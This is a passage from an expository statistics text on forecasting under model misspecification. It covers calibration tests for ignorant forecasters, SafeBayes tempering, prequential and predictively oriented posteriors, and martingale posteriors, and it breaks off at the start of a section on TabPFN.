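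Foster and Vohra's survey lists other ways to catch an ignorant forecaster, such as limiting his computing power. The judge could read the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors, and fail anyone who doesn't give high probability to correct factorisations when they appear. The judge can check a factorisation quickly, but to pass without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which no known algorithm can do quickly on an ordinary computer. The test is artificial, but it shows that Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may need far more computing power than his judge.

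Another way to detect an ignorant forecaster is to ask what they would have said if the weather had been different. An ignorant forecaster cannot pass some tests of this kind, though the tests may take an extremely long time to expose them. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that the ignorant forecaster can pass again if the judge sees only the forecasts actually issued. Dawid's weak prequential principle imposes the same restriction, which is a serious drawback. It matters less when the forecaster is a program, because a judge can run the program on invented histories.

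The most practical option is to compare forecasters with one another. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart check whether each forecaster stays calibrated on the days picked out by the others' forecasts, and an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing if a rival knows the true chances. In the alternating town, this test exposes the constant 50% forecast as soon as another forecaster says 100% and 0%. But Olszewski and Sandroni found that when none of the forecasters knows anything, they can all pass a comparative test without coordinating.

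## A Bayesian regression with the wrong noise model

A coherent forecaster can do badly even when no adversary chooses the outcomes. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) generated data by a simple random process and applied exact Bayesian updating with standard priors. Their model contained the right curve and was wrong only about the noise, but over a long stretch of data the posterior favoured curves that were too complicated and far from the truth.

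### The simulation

A regression predicts one quantity, Y, from another, X, by fitting a curve. In the usual model, Y equals the height of the curve plus normally distributed noise, with the same variance for every X. In the simplest version of the experiment, the candidate curves ranged from flat lines to polynomials of degree 50. The prior favoured simple curves, giving flat lines nearly four times the probability of sloping straight lines and over 800 times that of degree-50 polynomials.

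Each data point began with the toss of a fair coin. After heads, X was a random number between −1 and 1, and Y was noise around zero. After tails, X and Y were both zero. The true curve is therefore the flat line at zero, and about half the points lie exactly on it. The model is misspecified only because it gives Y the same noise at every X, while the real noise is zero at X = 0.

The points that lay exactly on the true curve made the result worse. With 100 points, about 50 of them at the origin, the posterior mean curve bent away from zero to follow the noise. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same method on only the other 50 or so points, it did very well. *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, by de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, reports a similar simulation with wave-shaped curves, in which the squared error of ordinary Bayes rose as the sample grew.

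The main experiment used 50 input variables instead of one. Only the first four affected Y, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Half the cases had all their values at zero, and the other half had noise with a variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance was 1/40, or 0.025. This is also the average squared error of the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* reports that the error of ordinary Bayes was about three times the best model's until it had seen about 100 cases. The posterior also favoured models with too many inputs and implied smaller errors than it made.

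After that it slowly recovered. With 100 candidate inputs instead of 50, the recovery took much longer. In a control experiment with the same average noise spread evenly over all cases, ordinary Bayes did very well, and the extra inputs made no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from 30 simulated runs per setting that the posterior would never recover with unlimited inputs and the wrong noise model. This is still a conjecture for regression, though Grünwald and Langford had proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem. With finitely many inputs, a theorem guarantees that the posterior eventually recovers.

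The result persisted, on a smaller scale, when the easy points had a little noise, and most changes of prior did not help. One widely recommended prior worked well with 50% easy points but failed badly with slightly more. Standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, so a learner does not avoid the difficulty just by having no prior.

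### Good forecasts from bad models

All this seems to contradict a theorem that Andrew Barron published in 1998. If the cases are independent draws from one process, even one outside the model, the theorem limits how far the total logarithmic score of the Bayesian forecasts can, on average, fall behind that of the best single model. In the main experiment the limit is about 3 ln n after n cases, apart from a constant, or about 14 after 100 cases. By this measure, ordinary Bayes cannot do much worse than the best model.

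This happens because a Bayesian forecast is a mixture of the forecasts of many models, and their average can be good even when every model is bad. Suppose that on half the days in a town, the air is still and the temperature doesn't change. On the other half, it is windy and the temperature rises or falls by exactly one degree, with equal probability. A regression models the change as a slope times the wind (0 or 1), plus normal noise with the same variance every day. The right slope is 0, because the average change on windy days is zero.

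We can compare forecasts by the probability density they give to what happens. Over many days, the logarithmic score depends on the geometric mean of these densities, and a higher mean is better.

| Forecast | Mean density | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0, noise s.d. 0.71 (best single model) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Slope +1 alone, noise s.d. 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Slope −1 alone, noise s.d. 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
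| Slopes +1 and −1, weighted 50/50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Slopes +1 and −1, weighted 70/30 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

A model with slope +1 predicts a rise on every windy day and is badly wrong half the time. A mixture of slopes +1 and −1 predicts much better than either alone, and better than slope 0. The mixture is narrow on still days, when the two slopes agree, and wide on windy days, when they disagree. No single model can vary its width this way, because each has the same noise on all days. The mixture can do worse when someone needs a single number as a prediction. With weights of 70/30, it predicts an average rise of 0.4 degrees on windy days, which gives a higher squared error than slope 0, although its density is still far better.

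With only three models, the posterior would not stay mixed for long. Suppose the data cover ten still days and ten windy ones, and the temperature rose on seven of the windy ones. If the three models started out equally probable, slope 0 is already about 1,200 times as probable as slope +1. In the polynomial regression, many different curves fit the past data about equally well, so the posterior stays mixed far longer. These curves all pass near zero at the origin, where half the points lie, and spread out elsewhere. Their mixture therefore has a small variance at the origin and a larger one elsewhere, like the real noise.

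Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. A good forecaster can store data in fewer bits, and here the mixture stored them in fewer bits than the best single model could. In one run of the main experiment, the mixture stayed ahead until about 100 cases. If a model is drawn from the prior and the data from that model, the mixture beats that model by a factor of e^K or more with probability at most e^(−K). At about 90 cases the lead had passed e³⁰, and a lead that large would have had a probability below one in ten trillion. In Dawid and Vovk's betting test, a gambler who started with £1 and used the mixture's densities to bet at the best single model's odds would by then have had over £10 trillion.

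How much the wrong noise model matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who uses the forecasts only to bet or compress data, and is judged by log score, has no reason to avoid ordinary Bayes, but the same posterior gives bad estimates of the regression curve and of the size of the prediction errors.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to let the data count for less. The tempered version of Bayes' rule raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

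$$\pi(\theta\mid\text{data},\eta)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)^{\eta}.$$

Here θ stands for a curve and a noise variance. A power of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the polynomial example with 100 points, the method chose a power of about 0.4. With that power, if one curve makes the data 1,000 times as probable as another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of only about 16.

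Tempering works because, when the power η is low enough, the tempered posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior under a modified model that does contain the truth, so the usual convergence theorems apply. To check a value of η, we divide each rival model's density by that of the best single model, raise the ratio to the power η, and average over the true distribution. The value is low enough when no rival has an average above 1. If the original model is right, the average is exactly 1 at η = 1. In the temperature example, the average for slope +1 is 1.67 at η = 1 and falls to 1 when η is about 0.37. Nobody could write down the modified model without knowing the truth, but the unknown part cancels in the calculation. Tempering does slow learning by a constant factor.

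The right power depends on the unknown process, so the user has to find it from the data. Grünwald's algorithm for this, SafeBayes, has five steps:

1. List some candidate powers. The experiments used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order, and before each case compute the tempered posterior from the earlier cases only.
3. Score the actual outcome by the logarithmic loss of a single model drawn at random from that posterior, averaged over all possible draws.
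4. Add up the losses over all cases.
5. Choose the power with the smallest total, and use it for the final posterior.

This is a prequential method, because it judges each power by its record of one-step forecasts. The third step is crucial because scoring the mixture instead would reward hypercompression and choose a power near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this and the closely related approach of fitting the power by Bayesian means, and both failed. In the temperature example, the equal mixture of slopes +1 and −1 has an average loss of 0.57 a day, which looks better than the 1.07 for slope 0. Scoring a slope drawn at random from the mixture reveals the problem, because its average loss is 2.23.

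In the simulations with the wrong noise model, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes. It needed about twice as many cases as in the control experiment to reach a given accuracy, which is reasonable when half the cases carry almost no information. Doubling the number of inputs hardly affected it. With the right noise model, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes, except when Grünwald and van Ommen fixed the model at all 50 inputs, where it was better. They traced this exception to a prior under which coefficients much larger than the true ones were likely. On real data, de Heide found that SafeBayes predicted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London clearly better than ordinary Bayes.

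The theorems cover less than the simulations. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the best model if the ratio between any two models' densities has a fixed upper limit and the user averages the posteriors from all sample sizes. Models with normal noise do not meet the first condition. A later theorem covers regression only when the power is already small enough, and it does not show that SafeBayes finds such a power. Grünwald and van Ommen write that concluding it does needs "a leap of faith".

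### What tempering does to coherence

Tempering sometimes preserves coherence. For wet and dry days with a uniform prior, raising the likelihood to the power 1/2 changes Laplace's forecast after r wet days in n to (r+2)/(n+4). This is the ordinary Bayesian forecast under a prior equivalent to having seen four earlier days, two of them wet, so the forecasts remain exchangeable.

The result is different with normal noise. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the mean of some readings has variance 1, and each reading has noise of variance 1. His forecast for the next reading then has variance 2. If he simulates that reading from his forecast and updates by ordinary Bayes, his new forecasts, averaged over the possible simulated readings, equal the old one. If he instead raises the likelihood to the power 1/2 when he updates, the average forecast has variance 1.89. Learning from his own simulated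 data has made his average forecast more confident, which violates the martingale property.

SafeBayes goes further, because the power it chooses depends on the order of the data even when that order is meaningless. Grünwald and van Ommen call this dependence a major disadvantage. It rules out exchangeability, the highest grade of coherence, but SafeBayes still meets the lowest grade because it is a fixed forecasting rule.

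### Prequential posteriors

*Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the likelihood with exp(−L), where L is the total score of a parameter value's one-step forecasts on the data so far, optionally multiplied by a constant. Each parameter value's weight is its prior probability times this factor. With the logarithmic score and a constant of 1, this is ordinary Bayes. Other proper scores make the method usable with neural networks that can simulate tomorrow's weather but cannot compute the probability of a given outcome.

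If the model is wrong, no parameter value is the true one, so it isn't obvious what the posterior should converge to. Sinha Roy and colleagues follow Skouras and Dawid, who aim for the parameter that gives the best one-step forecasts given the observed history. For the laboratory thermometer with a constant offset, that parameter is the true temperature plus the thermometer's offset. The true temperature would be the best constant forecast only on average over many thermometers whose offsets cancel out.

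They prove that, under technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on this best parameter and takes on a normal shape. They check the main conditions for a simple time series, but not for neural networks. Their sampling algorithm is also approximate, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover its output.

Both larger experiments simulate how the method learns. One uses the Lorenz-96 equations, a standard toy model of the atmosphere, with eight slow variables that each interact with 32 fast ones. The learner sees only the slow variables. Its neural network has 4,442 parameters and forecasts from the last ten observations, and the posterior is updated after every 100 new ones. The comparison is with an ensemble Kalman filter, a common method for combining a physical model with observations, which used simplified equations without the fast variables. The filter was more accurate at first, but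 its accuracy hardly changed, and the prequential posterior eventually overtook it. This is fair evidence that a flexible learner can overtake a fixed wrong model, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the posterior from that of the network.

In the other experiment, the network forecast a pressure-related field over Europe one day ahead, on a grid of 8 by 16 points. It was trained on data from 1979 to 1998, with one update a year, and tested on 1999 to 2002. Calibration and accuracy improved steadily with each year of data. The experiment only compared the method with itself after fewer years of data, so it shows that the method learns from real weather, but not that it beats other ways of training the network.

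### Keeping several models on purpose

SafeBayes and prequential posteriors both aim to settle on one best parameter. As data accumulate, their uncertainty about it shrinks to zero, even if that parameter describes the data poorly. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong kind of certainty, because scientists shouldn't become surer of one version of a theory as they collect more observations that no version can explain.

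Their proposal changes the order of two operations. An ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over models that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi),$$

where the last term is a penalty for moving away from the prior Π. This scores each model separately and then averages the scores. The predictively oriented posterior averages the models first and then scores the mixture:

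$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi).$$

In the temperature example, the ordinary posterior settles on slope 0, with a mean density of 0.34. The predictively oriented posterior tends towards putting half its weight on slope +1 and half on slope −1, with a mean density of 0.56. It is designed to produce the kind of mixture that Grünwald and van Ommen treat as a fault. Which posterior is better depends on the purpose. Slope 0 is better for estimating the average effect of wind, while the mixture is better for predicting tomorrow's temperature, because it correctly predicts a change of about one degree on a windy day, in either direction. The remaining spread is not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, because more data do not remove it.

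McLatchie and colleagues prove that when some mixture beats every single model, their predictively oriented posteriors forecast strictly better than ordinary and tempered posteriors built on the same score, for large enough samples. For bounded scores, the shortfall from the best possible mixture shrinks at a rate of about log(n)/√n. These theorems assume independent data. They also prove that the posterior itself converges and that its forecasts become calibrated, but these results require some mixture of the models to match the truth exactly. When no mixture does, the evidence is experimental. In one experiment, on data from about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, a 21-parameter regression predicted redshift, a measure of how far light has been stretched on its way to us. At levels above 90%, the intervals from ordinary Bayes were overconfident, and the predictively oriented ones came much closer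 to their stated coverage.

One drawback of the method is that a user cannot update yesterday's posterior with today's observation alone, and generally has to go back to all the data. Another is that the posterior has no explicit formula. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) makes the posterior easier to compute by sampling m models jointly, and proves that the resulting loss in forecast quality shrinks in proportion to 1/m. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) extends the method to a flexible family of curves. In its example, where the data follow two separate branches, the ordinary posterior runs a single curve between them, while the new one keeps both.

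A persistent spread can also help show what is wrong with a model, but it doesn't always identify the problem. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a standard curve for the chance of success at each distance to 5,988 golf putts. Their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest there may be two groups of golfers. But each putt either goes in or misses, so mixing two such curves gives another curve of success against distance. The posterior could look the same if all golfers were alike and the standard curve had the wrong shape.

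### Revising the model

A defender of ordinary Bayes can reply that these repairs are unnecessary. The regression failed because the model was wrong about the noise, so the remedy is to enlarge the model to let the noise vary with X. The control experiment supports this, since ordinary Bayes did very well when the noise model was right. On this view, a tempered posterior is an ad hoc correction to beliefs that the user knows to be false.

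Grünwald and van Ommen accept much of this. They quote Dawid's 1982 advice to modify or replace a distribution when something it ruled out happens, and they agree that anyone who wants to understand the data should revise the model. They suggest using SafeBayes to detect when this is needed, because a chosen power far below 1 means that the model or the prior is wrong. A plot of the forecast's variance against X then shows where the problem is. In their experiment, the variance dips sharply at the origin, which no model in the class allows.

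Their case for tempering concerns models that people use despite knowing they are wrong. Spam filters and simple models of text treat words as far more independent than they are, and still work well. Nobody plans to enlarge such a model until it is true, and the user needs the best predictor it contains. Bad inference within a wrong model matters even more when an agent also uses the model to decide which data to collect next.

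Enlarging a model also fixes only the faults that someone has noticed. In the temperature example, a user might see that still days are different and set the noise standard deviation to 0.1 on those days and 1 on windy days. Slope 0 then has a mean density of 0.98, almost three times its old value. But the changes on windy days are never near zero, and normal noise around zero cannot represent that. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on windy days, an equal mixture of slopes +1 and −1 has a mean density of 1.26 in the enlarged model, so there is still an incentive to mix two bad slopes.

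## Learning algorithms turned into posteriors by simulating future data

The posteriors in the regression examples all start from a prior and a likelihood, but a random forest or a neural network has neither. It can forecast a 70% chance of rain without indicating how far that number might move as more data arrive. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) showed how to estimate this from a forecasting rule alone, by using the rule to simulate future data.

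They argue that people are uncertain about a quantity only because some of the data are missing. Someone who had seen every day of a town's weather, past and future, would know the long-run share of wet days exactly. Uncertainty about that share therefore comes from the unseen days, and a learner that can forecast one day can be run repeatedly to simulate them.

### Predict, sample, update, repeat

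Fong and colleagues call the procedure predictive resampling:

1. Train the learner on the real data and take its forecast for the next outcome.
2. Draw an outcome at random from that forecast.
3. Update the learner as if the outcome were real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, then record the learner's final estimate.
5. Go back to the real data and run the whole simulation again, perhaps 1,000 times.

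The recorded estimates differ from run to run, and their distribution is the martingale posterior.

After 7 wet days out of 10, Laplace's rule forecasts a 2/3 chance that the next day will be wet. In one simulated future, the first few days are dry, the forecast falls, and the share of wet days settles at 55%. In another, it settles at 80%. Over many runs, the final shares average 2/3 with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. They follow exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for a uniform prior, although the simulation used no prior.

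The ordinary bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, also retrains a learner on artificial data, but it draws a new data set of the same size from the real cases, with replacement. The difference matters when data are scarce. After three wet days out of three, every bootstrap sample consists of three wet days, so Laplace's rule always gives an 80% chance of a wet day and the bootstrap gives no spread. The martingale posterior also averages 80%, but with a standard deviation of 16 points, because some simulated futures contain many dry days.

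### Why a Bayesian learner gets its own posterior back

The match for Laplace's rule is an instance of a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. We can simulate an endless future from a Bayesian learner in two ways. We can draw a value of θ from the posterior and generate every outcome from it, or we can draw outcomes one at a time from the learner's forecasts, updating the learner after each. Both methods give the same probability distribution over futures, because each forecast is an average over the current posterior.

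With the first way, the learner's estimate converges to the θ we drew, provided that different values of θ produce distinguishable data. The final estimate therefore has the posterior distribution. Drawing one outcome at a time gives each future the same probability as the first way does, so the final estimate has the posterior distribution in that case too.

Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten readings of a quantity whose true value is 2, each with normal noise of variance 1. The prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 1.84 and variance 1/11. They simulated 1,000 further readings in each run, and the distribution of the final estimates across runs closely matched this posterior.

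A non-Bayesian learner may have no posterior to recover, so Fong and colleagues impose two conditions that they call predictive coherence. The simulated forecasts must converge with probability one, and the average of their limits must equal the current forecast, because a learner cannot gain information from data it simulated itself. The martingale property guarantees both, so the method requires the middle grade of coherence but not exchangeability.

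Without exchangeability, the forecast may depend on the order of the data, so Fong and colleagues average it over ten random orders. Giving up exchangeability makes their method faster. On a set of 82 galaxy velocities, it produced 1,000 draws in 2 seconds, while the usual simulation for a comparable Bayesian model took 25 seconds. The two gave similar uncertainty bands, although the new method tended to find four peaks in the distribution of velocities and the Bayesian model five.

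### One rule, two step sizes

How much does the martingale property guarantee? A simple learner for wet and dry days moves its forecast p part of the way towards each outcome x, which is 1 for wet and 0 for dry:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + a\,(x-p).$$

The number a is the step. If the learner draws x from its own forecast, p rises by a(1 − p) with probability p and falls by ap with probability 1 − p. These changes cancel on average, so the learner has the martingale property for any choice of steps.

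A forecast follows Laplace's rule if it starts at 1/2 and moves 1/(n+3) of the way toward each day's outcome, where n is the number of earlier days. A wet first day moves it a third of the way from 1/2 to 1, giving 2/3, and a second wet day moves it a quarter of the remaining distance, giving 3/4.

Now suppose the step is 1/2 every time, again starting from 1/2. For the history 1,1,0, the learner gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/8, whose product is 3/64 (0.047). For 0,1,1, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 5/8, whose product is 5/64 (0.078). The order matters, so no prior on θ can produce these forecasts.

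The martingale convergence theorem implies that the forecasts in the simulated future converge. Since a dry day always halves the forecast and a wet day always halves its distance from 1, the forecast can converge only to 1, with every day wet from some point on, or to 0, with every day dry from some point on. After a single wet day, the learner assigns 75% probability to the weather eventually becoming endless rain and 25% to it becoming endless drought. It assigns 58% probability to no dry day ever occurring again. Even after ten years of mixed weather, it would assign probability 1 to the mixture eventually ending.

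A short calculation shows how the steps control this. On average, each simulated day multiplies p(1 − p) by 1 − a², so the variance of the final forecast is

$$p(1-p)\Bigl[1-\prod_i (1-a_i^2)\Bigr],$$

where the product runs over all future steps. For Laplace's rule after n days, this equals p(1 − p)/(n+3), which is the variance of the usual posterior. For a constant step of 1/2, the product is zero and the variance is p(1 − p), the largest possible. That happens only when all the probability is on 0 and 1.

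The current forecast sets the centre of the martingale posterior, and the sizes of the learner's future steps set its width. If Laplace's rule gives 50% after 97 days, the standard deviation is 5 points. If the learner took steps half as large from then on, today's forecast would be the same and the martingale property would still hold, but the standard deviation would be 2.5 points. The martingale property therefore doesn't determine the width.

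Fong and colleagues faced this choice with their rules for continuous quantities, which move a fraction of the probability towards each new observation. Earlier work had suggested a fraction of 1/(i+1) for the i-th observation. This forecast well, but simulations from it showed too little uncertainty. They replaced it with (2 − 1/i)/(i+1), which is nearly twice as large in the long run. They derived this fraction by simplifying a standard Bayesian model, and the resulting uncertainty resembled that model's.

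They also discuss when such a rule learns the truth from real data. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the influence of the starting guess fades, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the forecasts stop fluctuating with each new observation. A constant step fails the second requirement. Their proof that the forecasts approach the true distribution also needs steps below 0.4/(i+1), about a fifth of the size they recommend for measuring uncertainty. The theory therefore doesn't yet support a single choice of steps for both purposes.

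Testing the constant-step learner on real data would quickly reveal its poor forecasts. If the days are like tosses of a fair coin, its long-run average Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Checking the martingale property cannot reveal this fault because the property concerns only data that the learner itself generates.

### Algorithms that are nearly optimal on unknown tasks

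A user needs some reason to believe that the learner's simulated data resemble what will actually be observed. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms*, look for that reason in the algorithm's performance on other problems. In their example, someone with new images to classify chooses an algorithm because published papers report that it does well on similar data sets. This person is loosely treating the old and new data sets as random draws from one large collection of tasks. Nobody can write down the distribution of those tasks, but if it exists, it acts as a prior, and the ideal method would be Bayesian updating from it.

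Their theorem concerns learners that keep a single best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty attached. In words, it assumes:

- The algorithm's average error across tasks is almost as low as that of the ideal Bayesian method. This must hold at every sample size from the real one up to the end of the simulation.
- When the algorithm learns from data drawn from its own current estimate, the estimate barely moves on average, compared with the uncertainty that remains.
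- The algorithm is stable. Similar data and similar starting estimates lead to similar updates, and the updates shrink as data accumulate.
- The algorithm involves no randomness of its own, and each update uses only the current estimate and the newest observation.

Many algorithms nearly satisfy the second assumption. A common way to train a model is to adjust its parameters after each observation to make that observation more probable. If the observation is drawn from the model itself, the average adjustment is zero.

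The martingale posterior is close to the Bayesian posterior for the unknown task distribution. Averaged over tasks, the distance between them is small compared with the width of the posterior, so the user can approximate the Bayesian posterior without knowing the prior.

Suppose the long-run shares of wet days in a country's towns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a learner estimates each town's share by the observed frequency. With 20 days of data, its average squared error is 10% higher than that of Laplace's rule, which is ideal here. If 14 of the 20 days were wet, simulating future days from the frequency rule gives a long-run share that averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correct posterior has a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

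Wang and Holmes verify their assumptions for running averages of this kind and for a linear model with infinitely many parameters. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks as people train them in practice. In a simulation where they knew the task distribution, they pretrained a network on up to 400 related regression problems and then gave it a new one with 5 to 40 observations. As the pretraining data grew, the martingale posterior moved closer to the true posterior relative to its width, and its 90% intervals came to contain the truth about 90% of the time.

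### Comparisons with ensembles and the bootstrap

For larger models, Wang and Holmes simulate data in batches, retrain after each batch, and average the final models into one forecaster. They compared this method with the bootstrap and with deep ensembles, which train the same network several times from different random starting points.

The methods differed most clearly in their error bars. In one experiment, a neural network had to predict the effects of setting certain variables to chosen values in eight synthetic problems, each with a known answer and 100 observations. On average, nominal 90% intervals contained the truth 88% of the time for the simulation method, 72% for the bootstrap and 29% for deep ensembles. The members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data and differ only through their starting points, so their spread need not reflect how much uncertainty the data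 leave. Wang and Holmes simulated only about six times as many points as they had real ones, and they widened their intervals to compensate.

The forecasts themselves improved less. On 30 public classification data sets, XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.215. Bootstrapping reduced it to 0.207 and the simulation method to 0.200. The corresponding averages for AutoGluon, which automatically combines many kinds of model, were 0.214, 0.190 and 0.185. With AutoGluon, the simulation method's advantage in accuracy over the bootstrap was not statistically significant.

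A third set of experiments used Gaussian processes, which are flexible Bayesian models of curves, on nine standard data sets. With 300 training cases, the simulation method had an average rank of 1.1 on the logarithmic score, compared with 2.2 for an ensemble and 3.0 for the bootstrap. With 75 cases, it still had the best average rank, 1.6 compared with 2.0 for the bootstrap, but the bootstrap had the better mean score on most of the data sets.

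These results are good evidence that the method is useful, especially for computing error bars when data are scarce. They don't test the theorem, because for real data sets nobody knows the posterior the method is supposed to recover.

### Consistent by its own lights, and still beaten

*Bayes with No Shame* raises a different objection, that a learner with the martingale property can still do worse than another rule whatever the truth is. Its example is again the frequency rule, this time judged by the logarithmic score. The rule that beats it is Bayesian, with a prior that favours values of θ near 0 and 1, and gives the forecast (r + ½)/(n + 1).

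After five dry days, the frequency rule gives rain a probability of 0% and the rival gives it 8%, so if the sixth day is wet, the frequency rule's penalty is infinite. This sequence can occur in any town where the chance of rain is strictly between 0 and 1, so the frequency rule's expected penalty there is infinite and the rival's is finite. Statisticians say the rival dominates the frequency rule.

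After five dry days, the frequency rule gives the sixth day probability 1 of being dry, so its expected penalty under its own forecast is zero. *Bayes with No Shame* compares this to Dawid's coherent forecaster of 1982, who must always expect to be calibrated. Simulating future days from the rule doesn't help, because every simulated day is dry and the martingale posterior puts all its probability on every future day being dry.

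The argument depends on the infinite penalty, as the paper acknowledges. With squared error, neither rule is better in every town, so the choice depends on which towns the user expects to meet. After ten days in a town where the true chance of rain is 50%, the rival's expected squared error is 0.021 and the frequency rule's is 0.025. If the true chance is 2%, the rival's is 0.0035 and the frequency rule's is 0.0020.

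Wang and Holmes measure the squared error of the learner's estimate, averaged over tasks, and their analysis allows the frequency rule. Their guarantee can therefore hold even when the expected logarithmic penalty is infinite. A user who will be judged by the logarithmic score, or who will bet on the forecasts, needs a separate check for forecasts of 0% and 100%.

*Bayes with No Shame* also recalls a classical theorem that bears on whether a learner can do without a prior. Under certain technical conditions, any rule that no other rule dominates is the Bayesian answer for some prior, or a limit of such answers. A learner with no stated prior must therefore either behave, at each sample size, as if it had one, or be dominated by another rule that does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

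### Forecasts that drift

Many practical learners lack the martingale property. A kernel estimator, for example, forecasts the next reading by picking a past reading at random and adding noise. If it treats a simulated reading as data, later forecasts sometimes add noise to a number that already contains noise, so the forecasts widen on average with every simulated reading.

Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, show that such learners can still yield a kind of posterior if the drift shrinks quickly enough. They compare the learner's forecast for the next observation with its forecast, made at the same moment, for the one after that. The two are identical under the martingale property. Battiston and Cappello let the probabilities differ by a small amount at each stage, provided that these amounts have a finite sum. They prove that the simulated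 forecasts then converge to a limit with probability one, and that far enough into the future the simulated data behave as if exchangeable. They interpret the distribution of the limit before any data as an implied prior, and its distribution given the data as a posterior.

The kernel estimator fits this description if its noise shrinks as readings accumulate. If the noise never shrinks, the widening at each step falls only in proportion to 1/n, so the total widening grows without limit. Other examples include an online random forest and, under some conditions, a bootstrap that draws new data from a fitted model.

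Under the weaker condition, the long-run share of wet days, averaged over simulated futures, need not equal today's forecast. The rule with a prior worth √n imaginary days, half of them wet, satisfies this condition because its drift shrinks like n^(−3/2). After one wet day it gives rain a 75% chance, but the long-run share of wet days averages about 63% over many simulated futures. A user would have to decide which number to believe, and the theorem doesn't settle that choice.

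Weakening the condition does not remove the absurd beliefs either, because the constant-step learner has no drift and easily satisfies it. The convergence results ensure that a learner's simulated futures define a distribution, but they don't show that the distribution is sensible. Only Wang and Holmes try to determine whether it is.

### A prior over tasks

One objection to their answer is that it merely replaces a hidden prior with a hidden assumption about tasks, and this is largely true. Suppose that in another country the long-run share of wet days is between 40% and 60% in nearly every town. A learner that again sees 14 wet days out of 20 and uses the frequency rule gets the same martingale posterior as before, centred on 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correct posterior for this country is centred on about 53%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The frequency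 rule's average squared error is now six times that of the ideal method, so the theorem no longer applies. The learner cannot tell from the 20 days of data which posterior is right, because the data are the same in both countries.

Wang and Holmes accept that users must justify their choice of algorithm, and that it isn't enough to call the result their subjective uncertainty. They argue that an assumption about an algorithm's performance is easier to support than a prior. Few people have an opinion about the probable values of a neural network's millions of parameters, but many know which methods have worked well on problems like theirs. Users can also make this kind of assumption about programs whose workings they can't inspect.

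That is a real advantage, though published results support the assumption only indirectly. The theorem requires the algorithm to be close to the best possible, but a benchmark shows only that it beats other algorithms, and nobody knows the best possible score on a collection of real data sets. The algorithm must also be close to the best possible at sample sizes larger than the user's own, because the simulation continues far beyond the real data. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so the posterior for an unusual town can still be bad, as an ordinary Bayesian posterior can be when the prior puts little probability near the truth.

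Simulation cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong, because the learner generates the extra data from its own predictions. In the temperature example, a regression that assumes the same noise on still and windy days would keep simulating still days with too much noise, and its estimates would become more certain. Fong and colleagues describe misspecification as an open question for their method. The user has to find such faults by comparing forecasts with real outcomes, as Dawid proposed, or by testing the algorithm on other data sets from the same source.

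The assumption about tasks is easiest to examine when somebody has chosen the tasks. Wang and Holmes note that models pretrained on a broad mixture of data sets fit their description, since training makes these models accurate on average over that mixture. If the developers generate the training tasks with a program, the program defines the task distribution, and anyone can compare it with the problem at hand.

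## TabPFN: a network trained to imitate Bayesian prediction

TabPFN is a neural network that forecasts outcomes in tables of data. A user supplies a table of past cases, such as days with their air pressure, humidity and whether it rained, plus a new case whose outcome is missing. The network returns a probability distribution for that outcome in one pass, without adjusting its weights to the user's table. Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained it on tasks they generated with a program, building on the prior-data fitted network that Samuel Müller and colleagues published in 2021. TabICL is a newer network of the same kind.

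### A prior made of synthetic tables

Training repeats four steps over millions of tables:

1. The program picks a random process for generating data.
2. It generates a table from that process and hides some of the outcomes.
3. The network forecasts the hidden outcomes from the rest of the table.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower its logarithmic penalty.

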